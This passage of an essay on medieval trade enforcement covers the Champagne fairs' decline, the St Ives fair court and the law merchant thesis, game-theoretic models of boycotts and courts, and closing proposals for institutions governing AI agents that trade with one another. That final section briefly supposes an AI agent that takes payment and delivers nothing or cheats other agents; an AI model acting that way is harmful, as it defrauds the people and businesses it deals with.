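Other explanations for the decline involve changes in trade. Gold replaced silver, Italians began to make good cloth at home, ships started sailing directly from Italy to Flanders, and Italian firms placed permanent representatives in Bruges and London instead of travelling to the fairs. The big swings in the price of gold and the main changes in Italian cloth-making came after 1315, when the fairs were already in serious trouble. Italian firms had also used representatives at the fairs during the fairs' best years. Direct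 sea voyages began in the 1270s, early enough to have contributed to the decline, but they cost more than the land route, and Edwards and Ogilvie think merchants chose them because war had made the roads dangerous. If so, the switch to ships was partly a result of the same conflicts. Wars in Italy, Flanders and France then kept merchants off the roads for much of the fourteenth century, so the crown's policies explain why the decline began better than why it lasted.

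#### Why a king might ruin his own fairs

Ogilvie concludes in *Medieval Champagne Fairs* that public authorities can help or harm trade. The fairs flourished when rulers offered their services to everyone, and trade moved elsewhere when rulers reserved them for privileged groups. This does not explain why the counts governed the fairs so much better than the king did.

One likely reason is that the counts had more to lose. The fairs brought them a large part of the money they used to reward allies and attract vassals. Like the judge in the 1990 model who stays honest for the sake of future fees, they could expect to lose more than they gained by robbing the merchants. Philip IV depended less on the fairs because he had a whole kingdom to tax, and he needed money for a war.

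A rough calculation suggests that the arrests may even have made financial sense to the king. Merchants from Ypres alone lost an estimated 26,000 livres in 1297, more than three times the tax yield of the five fairs in their best year. Receipts afterwards were about 5,060 livres a year lower than in 1296. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 would value that lost income at about 45,600 livres and so lose by robbing the merchants, while one with a discount factor of 0.8 would value it at only about 20,200 livres and gain. The king cannot have received everything that Ypres lost, but he also took goods from other Flemish towns, and being at war may well have made him impatient for money.

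The merchants could respond only by taking their business elsewhere, because the court that heard appeals against the fair-wardens belonged to the king, and no one could ban him from the fairs. In 1295 merchants from northern Italy had already offered the count of Flanders money for permission to set up headquarters in Ghent. Between about 1315 and 1322 the fair-wardens and French merchants proposed reforms to revive the fairs, and the crown issued a series of ordinances but kept the ban on exporting wool. The last important group of Italians left in 1350.

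## English fair courts and the idea of one merchant law for Europe

Several legal scholars and economists believe that merchants all over medieval Europe lived under a law of their own, the *law merchant* or *lex mercatoria*, and the Champagne fairs are one of their examples. If these scholars are right, the counts' officials in Champagne could be an exception. The fullest English records for testing this claim come from St Ives, a village in Huntingdonshire with a large annual fair.

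### The claim at its strongest

Harold Berman gave the most respected version of this idea in 1983. In his account, professional merchants developed an integrated body of law from the late eleventh century onwards. It covered sales, transport, insurance and finance, and merchants elected judges from among themselves to apply it at fairs. Leon Trakman argued in the same year that only a law based on merchants' own customs could have served long-distance trade, so local rules gave way to it.

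Bruce Benson made the broadest claim about merchant law. Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, quotes his conclusion that for several centuries a private law governed "virtually every aspect of commercial transactions in Europe". In his account, merchants made this law, judged cases by it and enforced it themselves, and they obeyed it because other merchants would ostracise anyone who did not. If he was right, private sanctions once supported trade across Europe.

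Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, finds three claims in accounts of a single European merchant law: that the law was the same everywhere, that it was independent of other authorities, and that it rested on custom. One of these could be true without the others.

### Who owned the court and who gave judgment

In the early thirteenth century St Ives had one of the largest fairs in England, with merchants from as far away as Italy. Fourteen annual rolls of the fair's court survive from between 1270 and 1324. *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs 2002) relies mainly on 332 cases from these rolls that two earlier editors published.

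The court belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, whose abbey had received the fair from Henry I in 1110. The abbot or his representatives appointed the bailiffs, the clerks and the steward, who presided. The abbot also kept the fines, which brought him only about £8 in 1287, compared with £126 from renting out stalls and shops the year before.

The *suitors*, the people who attended the court, usually decided the cases, rather than the steward. Berman and Benson are right that merchants were prominent among them, but the villagers of St Ives, most of them the abbot's unfree tenants, took part too. Suitors also gave judgment in ordinary manor courts, where peasants had the same power that merchants had at St Ives. In 1295 another of the abbot's courts postponed cases because too few suitors had come.

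They could not easily avoid the abbot's authority either. Sachs found only one clear case of private arbitration, from 1287, and the court accepted the result only after the defendant had paid 12 pence in fines for both sides. Another litigant, who was claiming £20 in debt and damages, promised the abbot a third of anything he won in return for help.

### How judgments took effect

If a defendant stayed away, the abbot's men seized something he owned, such as a horse or a barrel, and its value could eventually go to the plaintiff. They could also take a losing defendant to jail. This public force depended on the debtor or his goods being at the fair. In 1300 a creditor who had sued a man without assets received a tally, a notched stick recording the debt, so that he could sue again wherever he liked.

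A fair court did not have to accept another court's judgment. A merchant from Bordeaux sued at St Ives in 1275 after failing to collect his debts through the courts of Boston and Norwich. Sachs found hardly any cooperation between fair courts, so a debtor with an unpaid judgment at one fair could trade at another until his creditor found him.

### Disputes over a horse, a town's debt and some cloth

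In 1311 the court seized a horse to pay a debt, but two servants of the abbot of Burton-on-Trent said the horse belonged to their master. They offered to swear to this, but the plaintiff objected that an owner had to come in person. The servants replied that this would be unfair to any merchant who left goods with a servant to sell. The court called together all the merchants at the fair, English and foreign, who decided that servants could swear for their master "in this and similar cases". The two men took the oath and kept the horse.

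In this case merchants did make a rule, and they meant it to apply in future. But the owner of the horse was an abbot. His servants argued that the law merchant protected anyone who traded, even an earl or a bishop, and the plaintiff did not disagree. At St Ives the law merchant covered trade, and people did not have to belong to a merchant class to use it.

Before 1275 a creditor could also pursue a debtor's whole town. In 1275 William of Fleetbridge and his wife Amice successfully sued the community of Leicester at St Ives because Leicester's own court had failed to do them justice over a debt. In 1270 a German merchant sued the Flemish communities at the fair because officers of the countess of Flanders had taken fourteen sacks of his wool. The court excused communities that could show a royal charter of immunity.

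These collective reprisals fit Greif's theory better than the Champagne evidence does, because Leicester was held responsible for its own court's failure. Even so, the creditors relied on the abbot's court and officers. A royal statute of 1275 ended the practice for English towns, and Sachs found no later seizure of an English community's goods for one person's debt. The court did not always follow another clause of the statute, which forbade it to seize goods over contracts made outside its jurisdiction. In 1287 it heard a case that had arisen entirely in Bedford.

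The third dispute went to the royal court of King's Bench. In 1315 Simon Dederic, a cloth merchant from Guisnes in northern France, sued the abbot and one of his bailiffs. The fair court had seized cloth that Dederic's servant was looking after, and Dederic had not claimed it by the end of the fair. After merchants valued the cloth, the bailiff handed it to the plaintiff in the fair court case. Dederic argued that the law merchant at every fair in England required the bailiff to keep the cloth until the next year's fair. The bailiff answered that the law merchant required him to hand the cloth over when the fair closed.

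King's Bench summoned forty-eight merchants from four cities and towns to declare the custom, but no verdict survives. Sachs thinks both men probably believed what they said, because fairs differed on this point.

| Fair | What happened to an absent defendant's goods |
|---|---|
| St Ives, 1255 | The plaintiff received them when the fair closed |
| Stamford, 1281 | The court kept them for a year and a day before the plaintiff received them |
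| St Ives, 1299–1300 | One plaintiff waited more than a year for the value of a horse |
| Boston, 1301 | The plaintiff held them until the next fair, when they went towards the debt |

Dederic's plea is also awkward for Sachs, who says the St Ives rolls give no impression of a wider tradition of commercial law. Dederic told the king's judges that one rule applied at every English fair, and the judges thought merchants from four places might be able to state it. He had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but he must have expected the argument to sound reasonable.

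### How uniform were the rules?

The court decided only eleven of the 332 cases explicitly "according to the law merchant". The editors had chosen cases to illustrate commercial law, so the proportion in the complete rolls may be lower. However, the clerks seldom recorded the reasons for a judgment, so the court may have considered merchant custom more often than the rolls show.

Even these eleven cases are inconsistent. A man who claimed goods that the court had seized could prove he owned them by swearing an oath, with *oath-helpers* swearing in his support. The law merchant required five oath-helpers from Gerard of Cologne, who claimed some casks of wine, but only two from claimants in 1291 and 1311.

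*Lex Mercatoria*, a treatise probably written by a London lawyer in the late thirteenth century, states that under mercantile law a defendant cannot clear himself of a debt by oath. The treatise should be a good guide to any shared law, yet scores of defendants at St Ives cleared themselves this way. When Ralph Raven sued a cobbler in 1275 for 8 shillings owed for hides, the cobbler swore that he owed nothing, and the court fined Raven for a false claim.

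The rules of sale varied too. At St Ives a small deposit called a God's penny made a sale binding. In twelfth-century Preston the seller could still withdraw before delivery if he repaid double the deposit. In fourteenth-century Waterford, in Ireland, the buyer could withdraw by paying 10 shillings.

### Why merchants could manage without a common law

Trakman assumes that long-distance trade needed one law. Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, denies this and argues that custom could hardly have produced such a law. The most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes. Custom usually changed when people took it from one place to another.

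For example, merchants in two ports might agree that a buyer must reject bad cloth "promptly". In the first port, buyers inspect cloth on the quay, so "promptly" means the same day, while in the second they open the bales in a warehouse, so it means within three days. A buyer who complains on the second day would lose in the first port and win in the second, even though merchants in both describe the custom in the same words. Writing "three days" into the contract avoids the problem.

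A foreign merchant could also cope with local custom by using a broker, who could warn him about the rules. Kadens argues in the 2015 article that town governments further reduced the need for a special law by protecting merchants' legal rights. Before about 1150, most traders sold directly to consumers and usually exchanged goods for payment on the spot, which left little to dispute later. *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens 2004) argues that merchant custom might not have regulated commerce at all without official police power behind it.

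Because merchants could use brokers, the growth of trade is not evidence for a uniform law. Such a law might still have been useful, since brokers charged for their services.

### From a royal tax dispute to the internet

The idea of a universal law merchant appeared in England in 1473, when the royal chancellor said that a foreign merchant's case belonged under the law of nature, "which is called by some 'Law Merchant'". It became important early in the seventeenth century, when lawyers trained in Roman law were competing with common lawyers over commercial cases. Around 1619 Sir John Davies, James I's former attorney general for Ireland, argued that a universal law merchant, rather than the common law, governed foreign trade, so the king could tax it without Parliament's consent. Benson later used the same idea to argue that private institutions should take over law enforcement from the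 state.

In 1622 the merchant Gerard Malynes published a popular commercial manual that described the law merchant as a custom common to all nations. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge, used a similar idea to bring commercial practice into the common law.

Sachs credits the nineteenth-century German scholar Levin Goldschmidt with reviving the story, but Dyble shows that this is misleading. Goldschmidt's history of commercial law never uses the term *lex mercatoria*, and it treats the statutes of city-states as the main way merchants turned their interests into law. Dyble traces the modern theory instead to William Mitchell, whose prize essay of 1903 combined Goldschmidt's ideas with the old English term. The essay, on which Berman relied heavily, is arranged by theme, so rules that developed over several centuries look like a single system.

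Clive Schmitthoff, a German-born jurist in Britain, revived the idea separately in 1961. He was preparing for an international conference in London meant to overcome Cold War divisions in commercial law, and a law that belonged to no state suited this purpose. Some scholars from communist countries suspected it was a way of spreading Western law. According to Dyble, Schmitthoff was the first to make independence from territorial states central to the story.

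Supporters of private international arbitration used the medieval story to argue that merchants were once again making their own law. Foster (2005), in *Foundation Myth as Legal Formant*, parodies their version as a fairy tale about a lost Golden Age. In the 1990s some lawyers proposed that internet users and system administrators should likewise make their own rules. Sachs came across the idea in 2000 as an intern on a congressional committee, while working out which state's law should apply to an online fraud. *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2005), the revised version of the thesis, argues that the Middle Ages provide no model for such proposals, but takes no position on the proposals themselves.

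### How defenders can reply

Defenders of a single European merchant law can fairly object to generalising from St Ives, which was one fair in one country. William Holdsworth, a historian who believed in the law merchant, thought that English fair courts dealt mostly with petty transactions. Major Italian merchants may have known a more uniform law than the one these courts applied to small debts. But the objection also weakens the defenders' case, because much of their evidence for a distinct law merchant comes from England.

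The best English document for defenders of a single merchant law is a statute of 1353 about the towns that controlled the trade in wool, leather and lead. It placed merchants there under the law merchant and excluded both the common law and the customs of other towns. Sachs reads it mainly as a guarantee about which court would hear a case, and notes that its drafters used "law merchant" and "law of the staple" (the law of these trading towns) interchangeably. Kadens adds that there is no evidence of what the substantive rules might have been. A royal charter of 1303 gives the defenders less support, because it promised foreign merchants quick justice under the law merchant but required courts to settle disputed contracts by the customs of the place where the parties had made them.

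Others, including Berman and Mitchell, claim only that the main principles were the same. Berman admitted that customs differed in detail, and Mitchell that the law merchant was "vague and indefinite" on many points. Dyble replies that nobody has explained which differences count as details. In 1936 one admirer of the law merchant called medieval variations minor, yet complained of "fundamental" disagreements between modern laws over matters such as whether a buyer owns goods before delivery. If a universal law can contain differences of that size, modern commercial law is already universal.

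Dyble accepts that merchants created some new legal principles, such as protection for people who bought goods in good faith, and that these spread across borders. The principles spread slowly and incompletely, and merchants and university-trained lawyers borrowed freely from each other.

### Reputation at the fair

Sachs found no organised ostracism in the rolls and noted that some defendants appear repeatedly. This is weaker evidence against Benson than it looks, because a clerk had no reason to record that merchants were avoiding somebody, and a defendant who came back may have won his case or paid his debt. The rolls do show that merchants did not rely on ostracism alone, since creditors kept asking the abbot's men to seize goods.

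Verdicts were also a poor guide to which traders to avoid. In 1293 William Martin, accused of owing £11 to a London cloth merchant, asked the court to dismiss the case on a technicality. Two days later he produced a receipt supposedly from the merchant, who was sixty miles away. The plaintiff called it a forgery and asked for a jury. Martin argued that nobody could challenge another man's document. The court agreed, let him go and fined the plaintiff. Sachs thinks the receipt was almost certainly false.

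Reputation still mattered at the fair. In 1302 Christine of Darlington sued Adam Burser for £40, claiming that she had lost credit for six quarters of wheat because he had called her a thief. They settled out of court, and Burser paid a fine of 6 pence. But anyone who refused her credit may have done so only to protect his own money, not to punish her.

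## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets the five cases side by side, using the questions from the opening section.

| Case | Who classified the conduct | How the verdict became known | Who punished | Why they bothered | Public force behind them | How secure the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Farmers whom chieftains named as judges | Judgment at the assembly, then news from those who had been there | The winner and his supporters | Honour, revenge, a share of the loser's goods | None | Fairly good for procedure, poor for how often it worked |
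| Athens | Juries of several hundred citizens | Public trials, lists of debtors | Winners of private suits; officials in many other matters | Money, hatred, official duty | Substantial, but winners collected most private debts themselves | Good for procedure, though most speeches give only one side |
| Maghribis | Each merchant for himself, with elders or judges in some disputes | Letters and gossip | The victim and some colleagues | To protect their goods and their standing | Courts and rulers in the ports, mainly for debts and estates | Good for the importance of reputation, thin for a general boycott |
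| Champagne | Fair-wardens and several other courts | Hearings at the fairs, letters to the debtor's home authorities | Officials, sometimes including those of the debtor's home town | Income from the fairs, fear of a fair ban | Strong inside the county, weak outside it | Good for the courts, patchy on whether bans worked |
| St Ives | Suitors of the abbot's court | Open court | The abbot's men | It was their job, and creditors asked them to | Strong during the fair, none afterwards | Good for the court, almost silent on boycotts |

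Only Iceland had no public force, and there the man who carried out a verdict was usually the victim, a relative or an ally who had taken over the claim. There is much less evidence of community enforcement than the literature on these cases suggests. The best evidence is the letter from Abun, the Maghribi trader whose colleagues stopped writing to him, and the Icelandic ban on sheltering outlaws.

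### One verdict or several

Icelandic and Athenian courts could settle a dispute with a single ruling that the whole community recognised. The other three cases had rival judges or no judge. No higher court could settle the fair-wardens' dispute with the mayor of London, and each English fair court ruled only for its own fair. Among the Maghribis, each merchant made up his own mind, as Hayyim did about Abun.

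A common judge matters more when enforcement depends on more people. Suppose a boycott works only if at least eight of ten merchants join, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of believing the victim. At least eight will believe him only about 38 percent of the time. A creditor at St Ives needed the support of only one court and its bailiff. Fair courts could therefore operate alongside rival courts, while the Maghribis, who relied more on one another's opinions, had more to gain from a common judge.

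A shared judge also makes mistakes more damaging. If each of the ten merchants independently has a 30 percent chance of believing a false charge, fewer than two in a thousand innocent men will be shunned by eight or more of them. If the merchants all follow a judge who wrongly convicts one innocent man in twenty, fifty in a thousand will be shunned. Real merchants listen to one another, so their errors are not fully independent and the gap is smaller.

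### Refusing to deal, seizing property and using violence

Private sanctions in these cases took three forms, and they required different things of the person who imposed them.

A merchant can refuse to deal with a cheat as long as he has heard about him and has someone else to trade with. Even a weak or timid merchant in Fustat could leave a cheat's letter unanswered. But the cheat loses at most the value of his future dealings, so a boycott hardly deters a man who is about to retire. Masten and Prüfer point out that the same limit applies to fines in a voluntary association, because a member can leave instead of paying. A boycott also weakens with every merchant who ignores it.

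A creditor can seize property without anyone else's cooperation, and he keeps what he takes, so he has no reason to leave the job to others. But he must know what the debtor owns, find it and be strong enough to carry it off. Seizure fails when the debtor has nothing within reach, as one creditor at St Ives discovered. The creditor may also take too much, as the men who raided the Athenian trierarch's farm apparently did.

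Private parties can use violence against a man who has no trade to lose and no property to seize. It requires supporters who are willing to get hurt, and it fails against anyone who has more such supporters. Merchants can take back a colleague they wrongly shunned, and a creditor can return sheep he wrongly seized, but nobody can undo a killing, and the dead man's relatives may want revenge.

Suppose an overseas agent has stolen 100 dinars. His future trade is worth 60 dinars to him, and he has 30 dinars' worth of flax in the port. A complete boycott and seizure of the flax would together cost him 90 dinars, so he would still gain 10 from the theft, and only violence or imprisonment could deter him.

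Icelandic outlawry combined all three sanctions, since the outlaw lost his shelter, his property and his legal protection against attack. Theories of boycotts therefore explain only part of it. Masten and Prüfer leave violence out of their model.

### What restrained the powerful

An Icelandic farmer could leave his chieftain, and a merchant could stay away from the Champagne fairs. Being able to leave protected them only if they had somewhere else to go and the chieftain or ruler cared about losing them. Farmers lost this protection once one family held every chieftaincy in their quarter, and Philip IV robbed Flemish merchants despite the risk of emptier fairs.

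Masten and Prüfer note that medieval rulers offered merchants safe-conducts and legal protection to attract them, and that markets with unattractive laws died out. But a market could take decades to die out, which was too slow to deter a king who needed money that year. The last important group of Italians left Champagne more than fifty years after the arrests of 1297.

Athens relied more on its institutions. Most officials served for a year, and the city assigned jurors to courts by lot, so a rich man could not easily tell in advance whom to bribe or threaten. If he fought off a creditor, he could end up in debt to the city. At St Ives, a foreign merchant could sue the abbot in the king's court. These protections required an organisation stronger than the offender, and none existed above the Icelandic chieftains or, in Champagne, above the king.

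A leading Maghribi trader had a different reason to behave well, because even his minor correspondents usually held some of his goods and could keep them if he cheated. This did not help a trader like Abun, whom a leading man ignored.

### Small dealings and large ones

Athens, Champagne and the Mediterranean ports all used both courts and reputation to keep traders honest, and economists have tried to work out when each is useful. In Masten and Prüfer's model, traders live around a circle, and the distance between them represents geography or differences in language, knowledge or kinship. In every period each trader meets a new partner, who is more likely to be near than distant, and never meets him again. Each trader then reports what his partner did, and news of cheating reaches people near the victim more reliably than people far away. The community's only penalty is that the cheat's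 next partner may have heard the news and refuse to trade.

Suppose distant partners offer the most valuable trades because they have goods neighbours lack. Someone who cheats a distant partner then gains more and is less likely to suffer for it, because his next partner will probably live near him and far from the victim. Community enforcement therefore keeps people honest only up to a certain distance.

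A court has a different weakness, which is that suing may cost a victim more than he can expect to win. In Masten and Prüfer's numerical example, an honest trade between the closest neighbours earns each of them 1. If one cheats, he gets 1.4 and his victim loses 0.5. The court awards a successful plaintiff 1.5, which leaves him as well off as an honest trade would have, before legal costs. But suing costs him 1, and because judges do not know the trade well, a plaintiff with a good case wins only 45 percent of the time. His expected award is 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675, so he does not sue, and the threat of a lawsuit deters nobody.

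If the stakes are 50% larger, the victim can expect to recover about 1.01, which makes suing just worthwhile. A potential cheat would gain 0.6 but expect to pay about 1.01, so he stays honest. Community enforcement therefore suits small dealings between people who are close to each other, while courts suit large ones. Some dealings in between may have no protection from either.

#### How a court weakens a boycott

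Courts can also weaken the boycott of a known cheat, because people who could sue him successfully can deal with him safely despite his past. Suppose he would lose trade worth 10 if everyone who heard about him refused to deal, and half of that trade is with people who could sue him successfully. Once the court opens, they can keep trading with him, so he loses only 5. This makes it profitable to steal 7 from someone who cannot sue, which it was not before.

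The wardens' power to arrest debtors may have weakened boycotts at the Champagne fairs in this way.

A boycott can still help a court that makes many mistakes. If a thief would gain more from a large theft than he expects to pay in damages, the prospect of also losing trade may deter him. The boycott adds no deterrence if the court is enough to deter him on its own.

Courts can weaken trust between regular partners too. Dixit considers two people who rely on each other's word and would fall back on a formal contract if one cheated. The two merchants in the opening example each earned 3 a season from honesty, and one could get 5 by cheating. With a discount factor of two-thirds, all later seasons together are worth twice one season's profit, so honesty is worth 3 + 6 = 9.

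If a formal contract would bring each of them 1 a season, cheating is worth 5 + 2 = 7, and they stay honest. If better courts raise the contract's value to 2.5, cheating is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so trust breaks down and each earns 2.5 a season instead of 3. If the courts improved enough to make the contract worth more than 3, both would be better off than before.

#### Does the model fit the medieval cases?

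Masten and Prüfer assume that courts are impartial, can compel payment, never condemn an innocent trader and work equally well wherever the traders live. Champagne's courts worked less well at a distance, because they struggled to collect from debtors who had gone home. They gave the least protection to the most distant dealings, for which courts are the better choice in the model.

One explanation of why state courts replaced the law merchant also builds on this model. From about 1180, European shipbuilders made larger, safer and cheaper ships. The biggest early medieval cargo ships carried less than 75 tons, while by 1600 some in the Mediterranean carried more than 1,000. Merchants could then trade more kinds of goods in more ports with people they knew less about, so they needed courts more. On this view, states did not first have to become stronger, since England's royal courts were already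 powerful in the twelfth century but chose not to enforce private agreements.

This account assumes that merchants first relied mainly on reputation. Masten and Prüfer admit they found "surprisingly thin documentary support" for the idea that ostracism enforced merchant courts' decisions, and claim only that these courts depended on the community more than later courts did. At St Ives and in Champagne, officials were seizing goods while the fairs were still flourishing, so there may have been no clear change from reputation to enforcement by officials.

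The comparison with Asia is more persuasive. China and much of India had large, unified empires for long periods, yet their merchants kept relying on kin, guilds and people from the same home region. A strong state was evidently not enough to replace private enforcement. Masten and Prüfer suggest that trade there changed less, partly because more of it went overland and ships stayed smaller. Their model does not rule out cultural explanations.

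### Why a middle-sized community may do worst

Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, argues that when the trading world is small enough, everyone is honest with everyone else. Once it grows beyond a critical size, the range of partners with whom people are honest will probably shrink.

In Dixit's model, traders are spread around a circle, and newcomers settle between people who used to be close. If a trader cheats someone on the far side, others there are now less likely to hear of it. The newcomers also give him a reason to be honest, because they are valuable partners he would not want to lose, but Dixit's calculations suggest that the loss of information usually matters more.

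An outside enforcer can solve the problem, but traders have to pay for the enforcer. In an invented example, each trader would earn 10 in a village, 11 in a town and 14 in a large region if everyone were honest, and the enforcer would cost each trader 8.

| | Without an enforcer | With an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Village | 10 | 2 |
| Town | 4 | 3 |
| Region | 3 | 6 |

The villagers keep one another honest without needing an enforcer. There are too many townspeople for this to work, but an enforcer would cost them more than he is worth. In the region, an enforcer is worth paying for, although people there still earn less than the villagers.

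In Dixit's model, the outside enforcer detects every cheat and can therefore replace community enforcement entirely. Community enforcement is still needed in Masten and Prüfer's model because the court makes mistakes and is expensive to use.

The cases fit Dixit's argument about size only loosely. Naharay's circle of about a hundred traders seldom took disputes with overseas agents to court, and Athens, with some 250,000 people, had hundreds of officials. But Iceland had no enforcer, despite having about 60,000 people. Its population was not growing in the century before the civil wars, and the concentration of chieftaincies explains the collapse of its legal order better than size does.

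### When a boycott gets in an enforcer's way

*Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that a community with police should sometimes not shun offenders as well, even though two penalties might seem to deter more than one. In its model, producers do work that benefits the whole group, and an *enforcer* does not do this work but can punish producers who shirk. The enforcer loses something by punishing, and does it only because he benefits from everyone's later work. If he fails to punish a shirker, all the producers stop working permanently.

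Suppose the shirker's neighbours also punish him by holding back work worth 1 to him. The enforcer loses the benefit of that work too, so he is willing to spend 1 less on punishment. If each unit he spends hurts the shirker by 2, the shirker suffers 1 more from his neighbours but 2 less from the enforcer, so the boycott reduces his total punishment by 1.

The best arrangement in this case is for the enforcer to punish the shirker once, as hard as he is willing to, and for everyone to go straight back to work. If each unit he puts into punishment hurts the shirker by only half a unit, the penalty should include community pressure. The shirker can work for a season while the others hold back or, if they can exclude only him, they can ostracise him. A group also loses a worker when it appoints an enforcer, so a small, impatient group with poor means of punishment does better without one.

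The result depends on who is hurt when people withhold cooperation. In the version for large groups, producers decide how much to work before they know whom they will work with, so they cannot withhold effort from the offender alone. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that harsher punishment may be possible if producers can single out the offender. A merchant who refused to write to Abun did not hurt a judge in Fustat, so the argument applies better to shared work than to trade.

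If producers know things that the enforcer does not, combining enforcement with a boycott can sometimes increase their contributions. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, each producer's contribution rises only from about 493.827 to 493.830.

Relying on an enforcer also makes accidents less dangerous. Suppose someone breaks a rule by mistake in one season out of a hundred. If that alone ends cooperation, the community will probably not last long. If cooperation ends only when the enforcer also fails by mistake, which happens one time in a hundred, the chance that it ends in any season is one in ten thousand. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention accounts of Somalia in which small offences led to major feuds.

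In a more realistic version of the model, senior enforcers punish junior ones, and only those at the top risk everyone refusing to cooperate. This resembles Champagne under the crown, where higher courts could correct the fair-wardens but only the merchants could punish the king, by leaving. The threat works in the model because all the producers stop cooperating at once, whereas the Flemish left Champagne long before the last Italians did.

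### Why five cases prove so little

These cases became famous because trade flourished or order seemed to last without much government. Because they were selected for apparent success, it is hard to tell from them what private enforcement contributed. Suppose that 40 trading groups boycotted cheats and 40 did not, and that ten of each kind prospered, so boycotts made no difference. A historian who studies only the prosperous groups will find ten that boycotted cheats and may well credit the boycotts. To avoid this mistake, the historian would need to know about the 30 groups that boycotted cheats and still failed, but such groups leave few records.

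The surviving records also influence what historians find. The St Ives evidence comes from a court's own rolls, which show people using the court, while the Maghribi evidence consists mostly of merchants' letters, which show them worrying about what other merchants thought. The two cases might look much more alike if the Cairo storeroom had held a Muslim judge's files and the merchants of St Ives had left letters. In Athens and Iceland, most of what survives comes from people with the money or standing to have their version written down.

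The cases are also not independent tests of the theories. Greif built his model to explain the Maghribis, Milgrom and colleagues built theirs with Champagne in mind, and a model usually fits the case it was built for. The comparison of China and India with Europe is more useful as a test because it includes places where courts did not take over.

### How to tell coordination from fear of officials

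A debtor who pays after losing in court may fear the bailiff or a boycott. Merchants who avoid a debtor may be following the verdict because they expect other merchants to follow it, or they may have learned that he does not pay. Better evidence could show which explanation is right in each case.

Comparing places that officials could reach with places they could not helps show whether verdicts worked only through officers or also by coordinating private parties. Suppose a court condemns a merchant who trades in ten ports, but its officers can act in only five. If only the officers matter, people in the other five will treat him as before. If the verdict also coordinates people, merchants in those ports will stop trading with him too, provided they know that others have heard about it.

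Looking at cash sales would help to rule out simple caution as a merchant's reason for refusing a debtor credit. A merchant who only wants to protect himself will still sell the debtor flax for cash. If he refuses cash too, he is giving up a safe profit, either to punish the debtor or because he worries about what others will think.

Timing and publicity also help show why merchants acted on a verdict. If they already knew what the accused had done but kept dealing with him until a court condemned him in public, the verdict must have given them something besides information about his conduct. If they reacted as strongly to a private letter from the judge as to a public announcement, common knowledge probably had little to do with their reaction.

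The letter about Abun names men who shunned him but doesn't mention a verdict. Hundreds of verdicts survive in the St Ives rolls, which include nothing from the merchants who heard them. To trace how merchants responded to a verdict, historians would need dated letters from several of them about a dispute whose court record also survives.

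## What the cases suggest for AI agents that deal with one another

An *AI agent* is a software system, built on an AI model, that acts and makes deals on someone's behalf. A shop's agent might buy stock from a manufacturer's agent without a person checking each deal. The two agents may have no information about each other's past conduct, like two merchants meeting at a fair for the first time.

Gillian Hadfield, who developed the coordination account of law with Weingast, has compared these historical institutions with those AI agents might need in several recent works. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that private record-keeping, and clubs that could exclude cheats, contributed significantly to the growth of trade before states regulated markets. They think AI agents will need digital institutions because people designed the earlier ones for people. They also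 say that a man in ancient Athens had to register as a citizen in his father's village before he could own land or take a contract dispute to court. The claim about courts is too strong, because foreigners could sue over their own affairs, but courts do need some way to identify litigants.

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) apply the coordination account to AI agents. They point out that the theory assumes only that members of a community pursue their own goals, so the members need not be human. In principle, one shared classification and decentralized punishment could keep order among AI agents too.

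*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) called for research on institutions that work without a central trusted authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reputation, mediation and contracts for AI agents among its research needs. The economists' models support the comparison with AI agents better than the medieval fairs do, because officials collected many of the debts at the fairs.

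### Agents outside the law, operators inside it

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI agents are not legal entities. A court cannot fine or imprison an agent, but the people and companies that operate agents remain subject to state law. If an agent takes payment and delivers nothing, the buyer can sue its operator. AI agents are therefore more like the Maghribi traders, who worked in ports with courts and rulers, than like Icelandic farmers, who had no executive above them.

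State law gives little protection when the buyer cannot identify the operator, when the operator lives in a country whose courts will not help, or when the loss is smaller than the cost of suing. Such small losses may be common if agents make thousands of small deals.

Even an identifiable operator may escape liability. Hadfield and Koh explain that few legal systems hold people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Someone who tells an agent only to make a million dollars may foresee very little of what it does. One remedy they discuss is to register every contract-making agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for all the agent's actions. Another is to give agents legal personhood, as corporations have. A victim could then sue the agent itself, which would need assets that a court could seize.

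The owner of an online marketplace can also shut out an agent that cheats. The counts of Champagne had a similar power over access to their fairs, but a marketplace owner is normally a private company, so the exclusion is a private sanction. Exclusion works only to the extent that the agent depends on that marketplace.

### Proposals for identity, certificates and shared rules

Chan and colleagues propose several tools that would make private sanctions easier. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company. The link can stay confidential. For instance, a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when a victim needs it for a lawsuit. A *certificate* is a checkable claim about an agent, such as which software it can use or how it handles confidential information. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry its certificates. Today's website login systems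 can't replace these tools because they don't connect an agent's actions across services.

A certificate of good conduct would be a public classification, and an agent that refused to deal with uncertified agents would impose a private sanction. The classification is reliable only if the certifier is. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. Untrustworthy websites gain more from a seal, so a seal given without checks may attract them in particular.

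Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want a *Model Specification Institution*, a body that says what the rules are. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would agree on standards for AI agents, publish examples of acceptable conduct, and answer agents' questions about doubtful cases as they arose. Democratic procedures, rather than AI companies, would determine who took part. An agent could consult this body before acting, whereas an Athenian learned a jury's view of his conduct only afterward.

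The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives examples of why agents might need this help. Suppose a retailer's agent is choosing suppliers, and many people on social media accuse one supplier of not paying taxes, or a lower court has found the supplier guilty. People disagree about whether a buyer should drop the supplier in either case, and the retailer's instructions about price and quality do not settle the question.

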